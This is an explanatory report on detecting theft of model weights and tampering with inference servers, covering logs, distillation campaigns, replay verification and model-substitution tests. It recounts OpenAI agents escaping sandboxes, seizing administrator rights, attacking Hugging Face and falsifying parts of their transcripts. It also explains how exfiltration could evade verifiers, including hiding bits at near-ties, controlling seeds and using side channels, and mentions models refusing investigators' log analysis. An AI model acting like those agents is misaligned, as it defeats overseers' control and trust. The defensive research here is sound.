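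In their position paper, Zhang and colleagues propose these checks but don't measure how many thefts the checks would catch or how many false alarms they would raise. The example is also a quick "smash-and-grab" theft, which suits this method. In a slow theft, no jump in traffic follows the download, but the download is still in the registry log if the company keeps its logs that long.

### Why a hijacked server's logs are unreliable

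An intruder who controls a server can delete log entries about the break-in, turn off logging, or add fake entries that look harmless. The usual remedy is to send every entry immediately to a separate machine where entries can be added but not altered or deleted.

The log machine can make later changes detectable with a cryptographic hash, a short number computed from a piece of data in such a way that any change to the data almost certainly gives a different number. For each new record r_n, the machine computes

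h_n = H(h_(n−1), r_n)

where H is the hash function and h_(n−1) is the previous hash. If someone later edits record 5, the stored hash h_5 no longer matches, and neither does any hash after it. An intruder who takes over the log machine as well could recompute the whole chain, so someone has to keep a copy of the latest hash elsewhere.

A separate log machine preserves whatever the server sent before the intruder gained control, which often includes evidence of the break-in itself. It can't ensure that later entries are true or recover events that were never recorded. If every server has to send an entry each minute, a gap may indicate tampering, though crashes and network faults also cause gaps.

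A second record kept outside the server helps more. The gateway's log of prompts and replies is one example, because a hijacked inference server can't rewrite it. Network switches also record connections independently of the server. If a switch recorded a connection that is missing from the server's host records, someone has probably tampered with those records or turned off logging. But the gateway log shows only which reply was sent, not whether the approved model would have produced it.

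Detailed logs also put sensitive data at risk. Zhang and colleagues describe a travel assistant whose logging system stores customers' card numbers and security codes in plain text, where staff can read them. They recommend measuring what proportion of sensitive fields the software masks before storage, and recording who reads the logs. However, masking limits defenders, who can't rerun the original prompt once the operator has deleted part of it.

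### Copying a model's abilities through the API

Logs can be complete and accurate but still hard to interpret when a model is stolen through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. When a competitor does it without permission, no weights move, the host records look normal and the registry log has no record of the theft.

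Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of distilling its Claude models. Anthropic counts over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes more than 13 million of those exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek.

Counting bytes would hardly have exposed this. Even at 10 kilobytes each, 16 million replies come to 160 gigabytes, which is small for a service that may send terabytes of text a day. Individual accounts would not have stood out either, because they averaged about 670 exchanges each, which one busy programmer could easily reach.

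According to Anthropic, similarities between accounts revealed the campaigns. The DeepSeek accounts had identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Variations of one prompt arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Some prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer that was already complete, which a customer would have little reason to do but which produces useful training data. Moonshot used several types of account, and Anthropic found the connection between them harder to detect.

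Checks that look at one user at a time may miss a campaign spread over thousands of accounts. Zhang and colleagues suggest watching for a user whose successive queries differ by only a word or two, or who receives replies with unusually little variety. Their example is a single adversary who sends about 50,000 questions. To detect a campaign spread over many accounts, defenders should group the accounts by payment, timing and prompt wording before checking whether a group looks normal.

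Grouping accounts can wrongly link a user to distillation. Anthropic describes resellers that give customers access to Claude through networks of fraudulent accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated requests, so an account in such a network may belong to the traffic of someone who has nothing to do with distillation. Anthropic gives no false-positive rate for its detectors.

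It also gives no starting dates, so the detection delay is unknown. Anthropic says it caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running and before MiniMax released the model it was training. Even so, the campaign produced 13 million exchanges, which is a lot of training data. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Anthropic named the three companies using evidence that only it and some of its partners hold. It reports that request metadata led to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that the timing of the MiniMax traffic fitted that company's public product plans. Fortune (2026) treats the charges as allegations, and TechInformed found that none of the companies had responded publicly when it published its article. Anthropic also uses the findings to argue for export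 controls on advanced chips, which it already supported. Shared payment methods and synchronised traffic are good evidence that someone coordinated the accounts, but outsiders have much less evidence of who did.

### Which alarms went off at OpenAI and Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face provides an unusually detailed public account of how logs and alarms performed in a real intrusion. No outsider had compromised a model; the attackers were OpenAI's own agents, which went far beyond their task in a hacking test. Hugging Face faced an unknown attacker, but OpenAI's problem was closer to an insider one, and it shows what host records, access logs and the people reading them achieved when software inside the company acted like an intruder.

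The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to have no open internet access. They could reach Artifactory, an internal store of software packages that works much like a model registry. They left messages for each other there and exploited flaws in it to gain administrator rights and a route to the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a dated timeline, and a longer technical report from OpenAI, published the same day, describes the alarms. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gives the victim's account.

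| Date in 2026 | What drew attention | How long it had been going on | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team at OpenAI saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet | Two weeks since the first message | The leaders handling the July outage were unaware of the message board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, in which one machine probes many others | One day since agents gained administrator rights in the package store | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
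| 5 July | An alert after the package store stopped working | Nine days since agents gained administrator rights | OpenAI took the store offline, fixed known flaws and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 16 July or a few days earlier | Hugging Face's software matched several security signals | At most five days since the attack began on 11 July | Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt machines and disclosed the attack on 16 July |
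| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual identity-related calls | Eleven days since agents regained internet access | OpenAI stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

OpenAI had three warnings before the attack, and all three were correct. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several such signs. The most instructive warning is the alarm of 27 June, which came within a day. The responders correctly traced it to a hacking test that was using the package store as a message board and a way into the network, but they let the test continue. A port sweep is unsurprising during a test of hacking ability, which may be why it didn't seem urgent.

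The 5 July alarm went off because a service had stopped working, and responders found the administrator-level break-in while investigating the outage. The agents had overloaded the store with their own activity. An intruder that generated less activity might have kept its access for much longer.

Records of new accounts could, in principle, have provided better evidence. According to OpenAI, an agent used the stolen rights to create a lasting user account in the store, and by 20 July responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disable 311 repositories. New administrator accounts are rare and easy to check, so an alarm on each one would have added little work. Many research jobs also logged in to the store with the same credential, and an access log that records only the credential doesn't show which agent used it. OpenAI removed the shared credential from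 new jobs on 5 and 6 July, but agents found another way out by 8 July.

Hugging Face did better. Its software uses a language model to sort security signals, and the combination of several signals exposed the intrusion. The attacker moved through its internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face later announced improvements, including an alarm that reaches a responder within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests that the weekend had slowed the response.

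OpenAI now runs software that reads a newer kind of record, the agents' written reasoning, and estimates that this software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is believable because the agents wrote quite openly about what they were doing, but the estimate was made with hindsight. Alarms in June and early July had already reached OpenAI's staff without ending the tests, so the new rule about responding may matter more. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false.

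OpenAI produced the timeline of its alarms, and advisers including the security firm CrowdStrike checked its key findings. An independent team from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research studied the agents' behaviour, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) did not cover how OpenAI detected or investigated the attack.

### Working out what had happened

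Neither company could identify the attacker from its own records at first. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. After its own alarm two days later, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files in an outside storage account that the agents had used. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack. During its investigation, it had also seen the same storage account and the address of OpenAI's package store. The companies matched their evidence on 20 July, nine days after the attack began.

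Hugging Face then reconstructed the attack in detail. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's technical timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, or one every 22 seconds on average. Much of the timeline came from the agents' own logs on an outside service where they had run code. Investigators matched those logs with records from Hugging Face's data-processing machines and API. Few victims will be able to obtain the attacker's logs.

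The large number of events also made the log hard to analyze. Hugging Face used AI models to work through it in hours instead of the days it would normally have taken. The commercial models it tried first refused, because the log was full of real attack commands and their safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available model, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. It advises other defenders to have such a model ready before an incident.

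The METR team faced a similar problem with the agents' transcripts, which record what each agent wrote and did. The team worked from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. It found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. METR cautions that its data left out a small fraction of the activity, and that it relied heavily on AI agents to read the rest, which they often did unreliably.

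In roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had also made parts of the record show a command other than the one that ran, although only on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both findings can be true if the monitors read a record that the agents couldn't alter, separate from the transcripts METR studied. Either way, investigators need to compare an agent's transcript with host records from outside its sandbox to know what the agent did.

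In an attack much like poisoning a model registry, the agents also replaced a container image (a program packaged with everything it needs to run) in the package store with one of their own, so that another test machine would run it. OpenAI confirmed the replacement and found no evidence that any machine downloaded or ran the false image. That finding depends on download records that agents may have been able to alter, since they had repeatedly held administrator rights over the store. A separate, append-only copy of the access log would be most useful in this situation.

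OpenAI has since set out to collect the same basic records across all its research systems: who logs in, what connects to what, and who changes the settings. It is also adding sensors to individual machines and setting tripwires, which are decoys that no legitimate program has a reason to touch. Decoys can therefore have a very low false-positive rate, but they catch only intruders who come across them.

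Almost all of these records belong to the companies. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists about whether outsiders could detect an AI system operating beyond human control. They concluded that outsiders cannot see many of the most useful traces, such as internal API logs. They rate detecting a system's unexpected outside connections as hardly feasible from public sources, but highly feasible for a regulator with access to private ones. They also call for cloud companies and other infrastructure providers to share data with independent monitors. The July attack supports that proposal, since Hugging Face's disclosure came three days before the alarm that led OpenAI to its own agents.

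## Replaying responses to check what an inference server sent

A defender can check whether the approved model would have written a logged reply by replaying the reply on a separate, trusted machine, called the verifier. With the same weights, prompt, settings and seed, nearly every token should match, so a reply that differs in more than a few places needs an explanation. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) found that over 98% of tokens matched exactly when replies were replayed with the right seed.

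### How a seed picks a token

Most modern serving software, including the widely used vLLM, picks tokens with the Gumbel–Max method and not with the running total described earlier. From the seed, the sampler computes a random number g_i for every token i in the vocabulary. It then outputs the token with the highest total

s_i = z_i + T × g_i

where z_i is the token's logit and T is the temperature. The numbers g_i follow the Gumbel distribution, and a computer can make one from an ordinary random draw u between 0 and 1 by taking −ln(−ln u). With this kind of noise, each token wins exactly as often as the probability formula in the first section requires.

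Take three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0 at temperature 1, and suppose the seed gives the draws 0.30, 0.80 and 0.50:

| Token | Logit | Draw u | Noise g | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.30 | −0.19 | 1.81 |
| B | 1 | 0.80 | 1.50 | 2.50 |
| C | 0 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

B wins with this seed, although A has the highest logit and would win about 67% of the time over many seeds. A's total is 0.69 below B's, so if the server sent A, rounding would not normally explain the difference.

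### Why honest replies don't match perfectly

Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can affect the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. In a forward pass, the order of addition changes with the batch size, the type of GPU and the software version.

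The resulting differences in the logits are small and matter only when two tokens are almost tied. If B's draw had been 0.65, its total would have been 1.84, against 1.81 for A. A server whose rounding gave A a logit of 2.04 instead of 2.00 would then send A, while the verifier's replay would produce B. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, may make this worse, because a tiny change can switch a token to a different sub-network.

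Rinberg and colleagues measured the effect by sending one prompt to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 1,000 times with the same seed. They arranged the replies as a tree that branches wherever two runs differ. About 95% of the points in the tree had a single continuation, and nearly all the others had two. When they ran the open model Llama-3.1-8B on their own machine, 99.8% of the points had a single continuation. Most of the variation therefore seems to come from busy, shared servers rather than the sampling method.

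When the server and the verifier use identical hardware and programs, special software can remove much of this variation, and the verifier then only has to check that the tokens match. Karvonen and colleagues expect that real services, which mix GPU types and software versions, will still need a statistical test.

### Why checking costs less than generating

The verifier feeds the model the prompt and the logged reply together, and one prefill pass gives the logits at every position. At each position, the verifier applies the seed and compares the winning token with the one the server sent. If the verifier generated its own reply instead, the two replies would diverge after a single mismatch, because each token depends on the ones before it.

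Generating a 500-token reply takes about 500 forward passes, one after another, while checking it takes one. The speedup is less than 500-fold because the single pass still has to process all 500 tokens. Karvonen and colleagues put it at three to five times, in tokens processed per second.

Cryptographic proofs can show that a server ran the right calculation without anyone repeating it, but they are far too slow. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a 2,000-token reply from a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 23 days to prove and another 18 days to check.

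A verifier can further reduce its work by checking only a random sample of replies. According to Rinberg and colleagues, if 1% of replies hide data, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 12,460 has the same chance of including at least 100. Rare tampering is much harder to catch this way. In the earlier example of 100 malicious replies among 10 million a day, a verifier that checked 1% of the traffic would have only a 63% chance of examining at least one.

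### How much a thief can hide in a reply

Rinberg and colleagues analyse weight theft as a game. An attacker who controls the inference server receives n random bits, which stand for the weights, and has to hide them in a reply. A checking rule, called the "warden", is applied to the reply and the seed, and either flags the reply or lets it through. An accomplice outside then tries to reconstruct the bits. The attacker wins if the warden doesn't flag the reply and the accomplice gets every bit right. A good warden keeps the attacker's chance of winning close to 2⁻ⁿ, the chance of guessing all the bits, while flagging few honest replies.

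Their warden uses a score, the fixed-seed sampling likelihood (FSSL). It is the probability that an honest server with this seed would send token t, given the harmless variation in its logits. The rule flags a token when

FSSL(t | seed) < τ

with the threshold τ set on traffic from a server that the defender trusts.

Measuring this probability directly would mean running each prompt many times, so the verifier estimates it by assuming that rounding adds bell-shaped noise to the logits. Let Δ be how far the sent token's total falls short of the winner's, and σ the assumed size of the noise. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues write the logarithm of the score as

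ln Φ(−Δ / (σ√2))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. In the three-token example, a server that sent A instead of B has a Δ of 0.69. With σ = 1 the log score is about −1.2, and a threshold of −5 lets the token through. With σ = 0.1 the log score is about −14, and the rule flags it. The strictness of the check thus depends heavily on σ, for which Rinberg and colleagues tried values from 0.001 to 1.

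The score also limits what any thief can hide. Let A_t be the set of tokens that would pass at position t. A choice among |A_t| tokens can carry at most log₂ |A_t| bits, so the whole reply can carry at most

Σ_t log₂ |A_t|

A thief can't hide data at a position where only one token would pass the check. If two tokens would pass at ten positions in a 500-token reply, and only one at each of the others, the reply can hide at most 10 bits. A thief who could send any token in the vocabulary could hide about 16 bits per token, or 8,000 bits in the same reply.

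This limit holds for every method of hiding data because it depends only on the number of available choices. But that number varies with the prompt, and an accomplice can look for prompts that produce many near-ties. Rinberg and colleagues leave open how far a determined attacker could raise the rate this way.

The estimated score also wrongly gave the worst possible rating to about 0.1% of the tokens that one model had sampled correctly. Rinberg and colleagues therefore added a second check, the token's rank among the raw logits. In their main results, a token with a low score counts as "suspicious" if it ranks in the top 8 and "dangerous" if it ranks lower. A suspicious token can carry at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

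They also derive smaller limits for an accomplice who doesn't know the seed. In their experiments, about 2% of positions had more than one acceptable token, usually two, which gives a limit of roughly 0.02 bits per token if the attacker has little time to search for favourable replies. Another theorem covers a server that must get fresh random numbers from a trusted machine before each token. It should give an even smaller limit, but with the same inputs the printed formula gives 0.86 bits per token, so it probably contains an error.

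### What the guarantee depends on

The limits hold only under a long list of assumptions about the rest of the system:

| Assumption | What a thief could do if it fails |
|---|---|
| The server has no side channel, such as the timing of its replies | Encode the data there and leave every token as it should be |
| The verifier runs honest code and the approved model | Make the verifier pass anything |
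| A tamper-evident log records every prompt, reply and seed | Log a harmless reply and send a different one |
| The choice of replies to check is random and secret | Hide data only in replies that nobody will check |
| Every outgoing message answers a logged request | Send extra messages |
| The thief can't choose or influence the seeds | Pick seeds with which the honest model happens to spell out the data |
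| The verifier can't leak the weights itself | Take over the verifier and send the weights from there |
| Nobody has unrestricted physical access to the hardware | Carry the weights out |

The paper is inconsistent about seeds. Its main text allows an outside accomplice to choose the seed for each request, while an appendix assumes that no attacker can influence it. The appendix's rule is safer because a thief who picks the seeds can send information without causing any mismatches. A provider that lets customers set their own seeds would have to withdraw that option or mix each customer's seed with a secret key.

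The verifier is the most attractive target on the list, because an intruder skilled enough to take over the inference servers may also try to take over the machine that checks them. But it is easier to protect, because it doesn't have to be fast and can run simple code that rarely changes. It can also stay disconnected most of the time and send out little more than its verdicts. If a company suspects that an intruder altered its software, Rinberg and colleagues suggest that the verifier run a version from before the break-in.

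### How far to trust the 200-fold slowdown

Rinberg and colleagues tested their rule on four open models, with 500 prompts from a public collection of real chatbot conversations and replies of up to 500 tokens. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, the rule cut the information a thief could get out to less than 0.5% of what was otherwise possible, making theft at least 200 times slower. Longer prompts, of up to 12,000 tokens, weakened the results slightly.

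The paper applies this to a 1-terabyte model and "1000Gb" of traffic per day. Stealing the model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. "Gb" normally means gigabits, and 1,000 gigabits is 125 gigabytes, so the unhindered theft would take eight days. The one-day figure is correct only if "Gb" means gigabytes here, and another calculation in the paper does assume 1 terabyte of text per day.

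The abstract gives the false-positive rate as 1% and the list of contributions gives it as 0.01%, which is probably the correct figure. The text of the results section gives no number, but the plots show the rate in percent, defined as the share of legitimate tokens that the rule labels dangerous. The rerun by Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues fits the lower figure. They drew streams of 250 replies at random, with repeats, from a pool of 250 harmless replies by Llama-3.2-3B. In one set of tests, 98.4% of the streams contained a token labelled dangerous, which is about what we would expect if four replies in the pool each had one such token. Four tokens in a pool of 52,367 is 0.008%, while a 1% rate would have produced more than 500.

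At a rate of 0.01% per token, a 500-token reply has about a 5% chance of containing a dangerous token by accident, so a company would have too many such tokens to investigate. The rule is better suited to limiting how much a thief can steal. For example, the company could hold back a flagged reply and generate it again.

The 200-fold figure also overstates the defence's benefit, because it appears to be measured against a thief who can send any token, at 16 bits each. Such text would be gibberish, and a much simpler filter would notice it. A 200-fold reduction from 16 bits leaves 0.08 bits per token. In the later tests by Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues, a thief who kept to likely tokens hid an estimated 0.12 bits per token in the same model's replies. The defence therefore reduces what a thief can hide by much less than a factor of 200 if the thief already has to write natural text.

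An attacker could shorten the theft considerably by compressing the weights first. The 200-day theft would take about 14 days with the roughly 14-fold compression that Brown and colleagues demonstrated on a small model, and about six days with the 32-fold compression they assumed. The check would still slow the theft 200-fold, because compression would also shorten a theft without the check, but the security team would have only about six or 14 days to act.

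### Detecting a changed model or setting

Replay can also reveal altered weights, a substituted model or a faulty server. It should expose an intruder who edits the system prompt or raises the scores of chosen tokens, as long as the verifier uses the approved prompt and settings rather than copying them from the hijacked server. As an example of a serious fault, Karvonen and colleagues cite a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks. It stopped the server from choosing the most likely tokens and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts.

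Token-DiFR gives each token a score equal to its shortfall Δ from the winning total. A matching token scores zero. The verifier caps extreme values and averages the scores over many tokens, since a single mismatch is weak evidence. It then compares this average with averages from honest runs, which can come from several types of GPU.

Karvonen and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a faulty batch of tokens scores higher than an honest one. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They also give a stricter version that counts only performance at false-positive rates below 1%. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model they found hardest, the results were:

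| Change to the server | Tokens checked | AUC | AUC at false-positive rates below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights stored in 4 bits each instead of 16 | 300 | 0.999 | 0.977 |
| The same | 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Attention memory stored in 8 bits per number | 1,000 | 0.979 | 0.718 |
| The same | 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 10,000 | 0.769 | 0.498 |

The abstract's claim that 300 tokens are enough to detect 4-bit weights is based on the ordinary AUC. A defender who can tolerate only a few false alarms needs closer to 1,000. The small temperature change went undetected here because honest runs on different GPUs already varied so much. When the server and the verifier had the same hardware and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it.

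The seed makes the check hard to cheat. Without it, a verifier can measure how unlikely a text's tokens are, on average, under the approved model, but a dishonest provider can adjust its output to match the expected average. When Karvonen and colleagues ran a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B and lowered the temperature until this average matched the original's, the simpler test did little better than guessing, while Token-DiFR, which uses the seed, still detected the change.

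The defender partly decides what counts as honest variation. One standard software package ran the Qwen model with deviations about as large as those from 8-bit attention memory, so the researchers left it out of their main baseline. They also did not test speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a service in which a small model proposes several tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them. If a server used it, a replay would need a record of how the server arrived at each token.

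### What activation fingerprints can and can't prove

Tokens are a crude signal, because a slightly altered model usually picks the same ones. Its activations, the intermediate numbers in the calculation, still differ. A server can send a short summary of its activations with each reply, and the verifier can compare that summary with one it computes itself.

Ong and colleagues designed TOPLOC to check an inference server's responses by replaying them. After every 32 tokens, the server takes the 128 largest activations from the model's last layer, because rounding disturbs large values least. It encodes their positions and values in a polynomial with 128 coefficients of 2 bytes each, and adds 2 bytes that the verifier needs to read it. This takes 258 bytes, compared with 262 kilobytes for the full activations of 32 tokens in an 8-billion-parameter model. The verifier recomputes the activations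 and accepts the response if their differences from the stored values stay below fixed thresholds.

Ong and colleagues report that TOPLOC produced no false positives or false negatives in tests with changed models, prompts and numerical precision. Karvonen and colleagues say that its single set of thresholds misses smaller changes such as quantisation (storing numbers in fewer bits). They propose Activation-DiFR, which multiplies the activations a by a random matrix P to get a much shorter list of numbers, f = Pa. It then measures the distance between the server's list and the verifier's. Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit weights from two tokens with an AUC above 0.999, and it needed 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy. Karvonen and colleagues trained a classifier for each method in that comparison, so TOPLOC's original thresholds don't explain the difference.

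Both kinds of fingerprint prove only that the text and the activations belong together, not that the model generated the text. An attacker who controls the server can write any text, run it through the genuine model, and attach the correct fingerprint. Fingerprints are still useful against a hosting company that wants to save money by using a cheaper model, because it would have to run the expensive model anyway to produce them. A thief who hides weights in the text isn't trying to save money, so this doesn't deter them. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, Activation-DiFR was no better than guessing at spotting a wrong seed when they limited false positives to 1%.

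A practical system therefore has to check the sampling too. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a model that its developers trained partly on text from computers they didn't control. They used TOPLOC to check the calculation and separate tests to check the sampling. Their verifier worked up to 100 times faster than the machines that generated the text. It can also check replies at random, with rewards for valid work and penalties for invalid work. Contributors don't know which replies it will check, so they have a reason to be honest about all of them.

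### Adding up weak evidence over many replies

An attacker who steals data slowly can hide a little in each reply and cause only slightly more mismatches than an honest server would. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues therefore combine the evidence from many replies. Their method works like a series of bets that the server is dishonest, in which the winnings grow large only if the bets keep succeeding.

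1. The verifier replays a reply and marks each token that differs from the one the seed prescribes. It also notes the margin, the gap between the two highest totals at that position. In harmless traffic, 10% to 40% of tokens mismatch where the margin is smallest, and fewer than 0.1% where it is widest.
2. It answers seven yes-or-no questions about the whole reply: was there a mismatch with a margin of at least zero, of at least about 0.04, and so on up to about 2.2? The researchers chose these cut-offs from 125 harmless replies.
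3. Another 125 harmless replies show how often each answer is yes on an honest server. The test uses a cautious upper limit q in place of the observed share. Even if the answer was never yes in 125 replies, q is 5.6%.
4. Each question has an evidence value that starts at 1. After every reply, the verifier multiplies it by 1 + λ(A − q), where A is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The size of the bet, λ, depends only on earlier replies. It is zero unless their estimated rate of yes answers exceeds q, and it can't exceed 0.5/q.
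5. The verifier averages the seven values and raises the alarm when the average reaches 200.

Suppose q is 10% and the bet is the largest the rules allow, which makes λ 5. A yes then multiplies the evidence by 5.5, and a no halves it. On an honest server with a true rate of 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the evidence doesn't grow on average. If a thief raises the rate to 50%, yes and no are equally common, and one of each multiplies the evidence by 5.5 × 0.5 = 2.75.

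By a mathematical result called Ville's inequality, a gambler who makes only fair or losing bets has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 200. That gives a 0.5% risk of a false alarm. Another 0.5% covers the risk that one of the limits q came out too low. The total of 1% applies to the whole time the monitor runs, however long that is. Each monitor has its own 1% risk, so a company that ran one for each of 10,000 servers could get up to about 100 false alarms.

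The guarantee also requires the prompts, the model and the serving software to stay as they were during calibration. Customers' prompts change from week to week, and providers update their software often, so a real service would have to recalibrate regularly. The server must be uncompromised during each calibration, so the company would need to be sure each time that nobody has broken in.

### What the test caught

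Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested two kinds of attacker on four models. The first doesn't know the seed, so it can't tell which token the verifier expects, and its mismatches often occur where the margin is wide. The second knows the seed and departs from the expected token only at near-ties, where honest servers also produce mismatches. It can send stolen data faster by accepting wider margins, but this increases the risk of detection.

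| Model | Harmless replies with a mismatch | Thief without the seed: median replies before the alarm | Thief with the seed: streams caught within 250 replies, by hidden bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41% | 6 | 0% at 0.007; 46% at 0.018; 100% at 0.036 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 87% | 10 | 0% at 0.010; 0% at 0.024; 2% at 0.046 |
| Qwen3-32B | 79% | 9 | 6% at 0.010; 100% at 0.026; 100% at 0.047 |
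| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 75% | 14 | 0% at 0.007; 0% at 0.017; 0% at 0.030 |

The test caught every stream from the thief without the seed and raised no alarm on harmless streams. Against the thief with the seed, it worked at the higher rates on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-32B but almost never on the other two models. Those two are mixture-of-experts models and produced three to four times as many harmless mismatches per token, some at wide margins, which made the thief's mismatches harder to distinguish. Four models are too few to show that the mixture-of-experts design is the cause.

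The evidence for the low false-alarm rate is mostly mathematical, since all 1,000 streams in each test reuse the same 250 replies. The researchers also generated the replies one at a time, whereas a busy server processes many together and has more rounding noise. Calibration can account for the extra noise, but the noise gives a thief more room to hide stolen data in the replies.

A provider gains a lot by keeping the seed off the compromised machine, for example by running the sampler on a separate one. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues don't assume that the seed would stay secret if an attacker took over the whole server. The theft method they tested also relied on an accomplice who could see the probabilities of the most likely tokens, which some APIs don't reveal. Hiding those probabilities blocks that method, but a slower one could work from the text alone.

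### Large weights and small secrets

At 0.03 bits per token, the highest rate that went undetected on Qwen3-30B-A3B, stealing a 1-terabyte model takes about 2.7 × 10¹⁴ tokens. A thief who controlled every reply from a service that generates a trillion tokens a day would need about 267 days. A thief who controlled a single server that generates 10,000 tokens a second would need more than 800 years. Compressing the weights 14-fold reduces these times to about 19 days and 60 years. A slow leak is therefore a realistic way to steal a large model only for someone who controls a large part of the service.

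A 256-bit encryption key takes about 8,500 tokens at the same rate, or about 30 replies of this model's usual length. Even a test that always catches the thief may do so after the key has been sent. On Qwen3-32B, a thief who has the seed and hides 0.026 bits per token can send a key in about 22 replies, while the median alarm comes after 85. A thief without the seed needs three or four replies, and the alarm comes after nine. Llama-3.2-3B was the only one of the four models on which the alarm came before the thief without the seed could send a whole key.

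A decryption key can be as valuable to a thief as the model's weights. Rinberg and colleagues describe a thief who copies an encrypted backup of the model from a less protected system and then needs only the key to open it. A provider can't rely on replay to protect such a key, so it has to keep the key off the inference servers.

### When the approved model has the backdoor

Replay compares a server's replies with those of the approved model, so it cannot detect a backdoor planted before the company approved the weights. Suppose an intruder poisons the training data of a coding model so that it writes insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears in the prompt. The inference server and the verifier load the same weights, so when the phrase arrives, both compute the same logits apart from rounding, the seed picks the same tokens, and the verifier finds a match. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge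 a similar gap in their scheme, which offers no defence if revealing the weights is part of the model's intended behaviour. A copy from before the poisoning might give a different answer, but the company would have to know which copy to trust, and the verifier would have to check a reply to a prompt containing the phrase.

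## Testing from outside which model an API serves

Replay requires the weights, the seeds and a trustworthy log. Customers usually have none of these and see only their prompts and the replies. Outside auditors, such as researchers and regulators, are often in the same position. Both want to know whether the provider is serving the model it advertises. In a model substitution, a smaller, compressed, fine-tuned or tampered model answers under the advertised name.

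Two copies of the same model often answer the same prompt differently because the sampler picks tokens at random, so one reply is weak evidence of which model an API serves. Auditors therefore collect many replies and check whether each possible answer comes up about as often from the API as from the genuine model.

### Comparing two sets of replies

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the problem as a two-sample test. The auditor sends the same prompts to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, such as published weights running on the auditor's own machine. For a closed model, the auditor can compare a reseller's API with the developer's official one, or an API's current replies with its earlier ones.

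The test needs a kernel k, a function that scores how alike two replies are. Gao and colleagues count the positions at which both replies have the same token, or the same character if the API returns only text. They then compute the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2 E[k(p, q)]

Here p and p′ are replies from the trusted copy, q and q′ are replies from the API to the same prompt, and E is the average over many pairs. The MMD measures how much more replies from the same source resemble each other than replies from different sources do.

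Suppose the trusted copy answers a question with "blue" 80% of the time and "red" 20%, while the API gives each answer half the time. Two replies from the trusted copy match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The probability is 0.5 for two replies from the API, and also 0.5 for one reply from each source. The MMD is 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18. It would be zero if both sources had the same distribution.

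Chance makes the measured MMD differ from zero even when both sets of replies come from the same model, so the auditor runs a permutation test. A program pools the replies, splits them at random into two new sets and recomputes the MMD, repeating this many times. If only 4 of 1,000 random splits give a value at least as large as the original, the p-value is about 0.004, and chance is an unlikely explanation.

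In experiments with two known kinds of change, watermarking and storing the weights at lower precision, the test had a median power of 77.4% with ten replies to each of 25 prompts. Power is the probability of detecting a real difference. The test also detected fine-tuning on computer code, even though the prompts were passages from Wikipedia. It almost always detected a completely different model, but for some pairs within Meta's Llama family its power was only about 75%.

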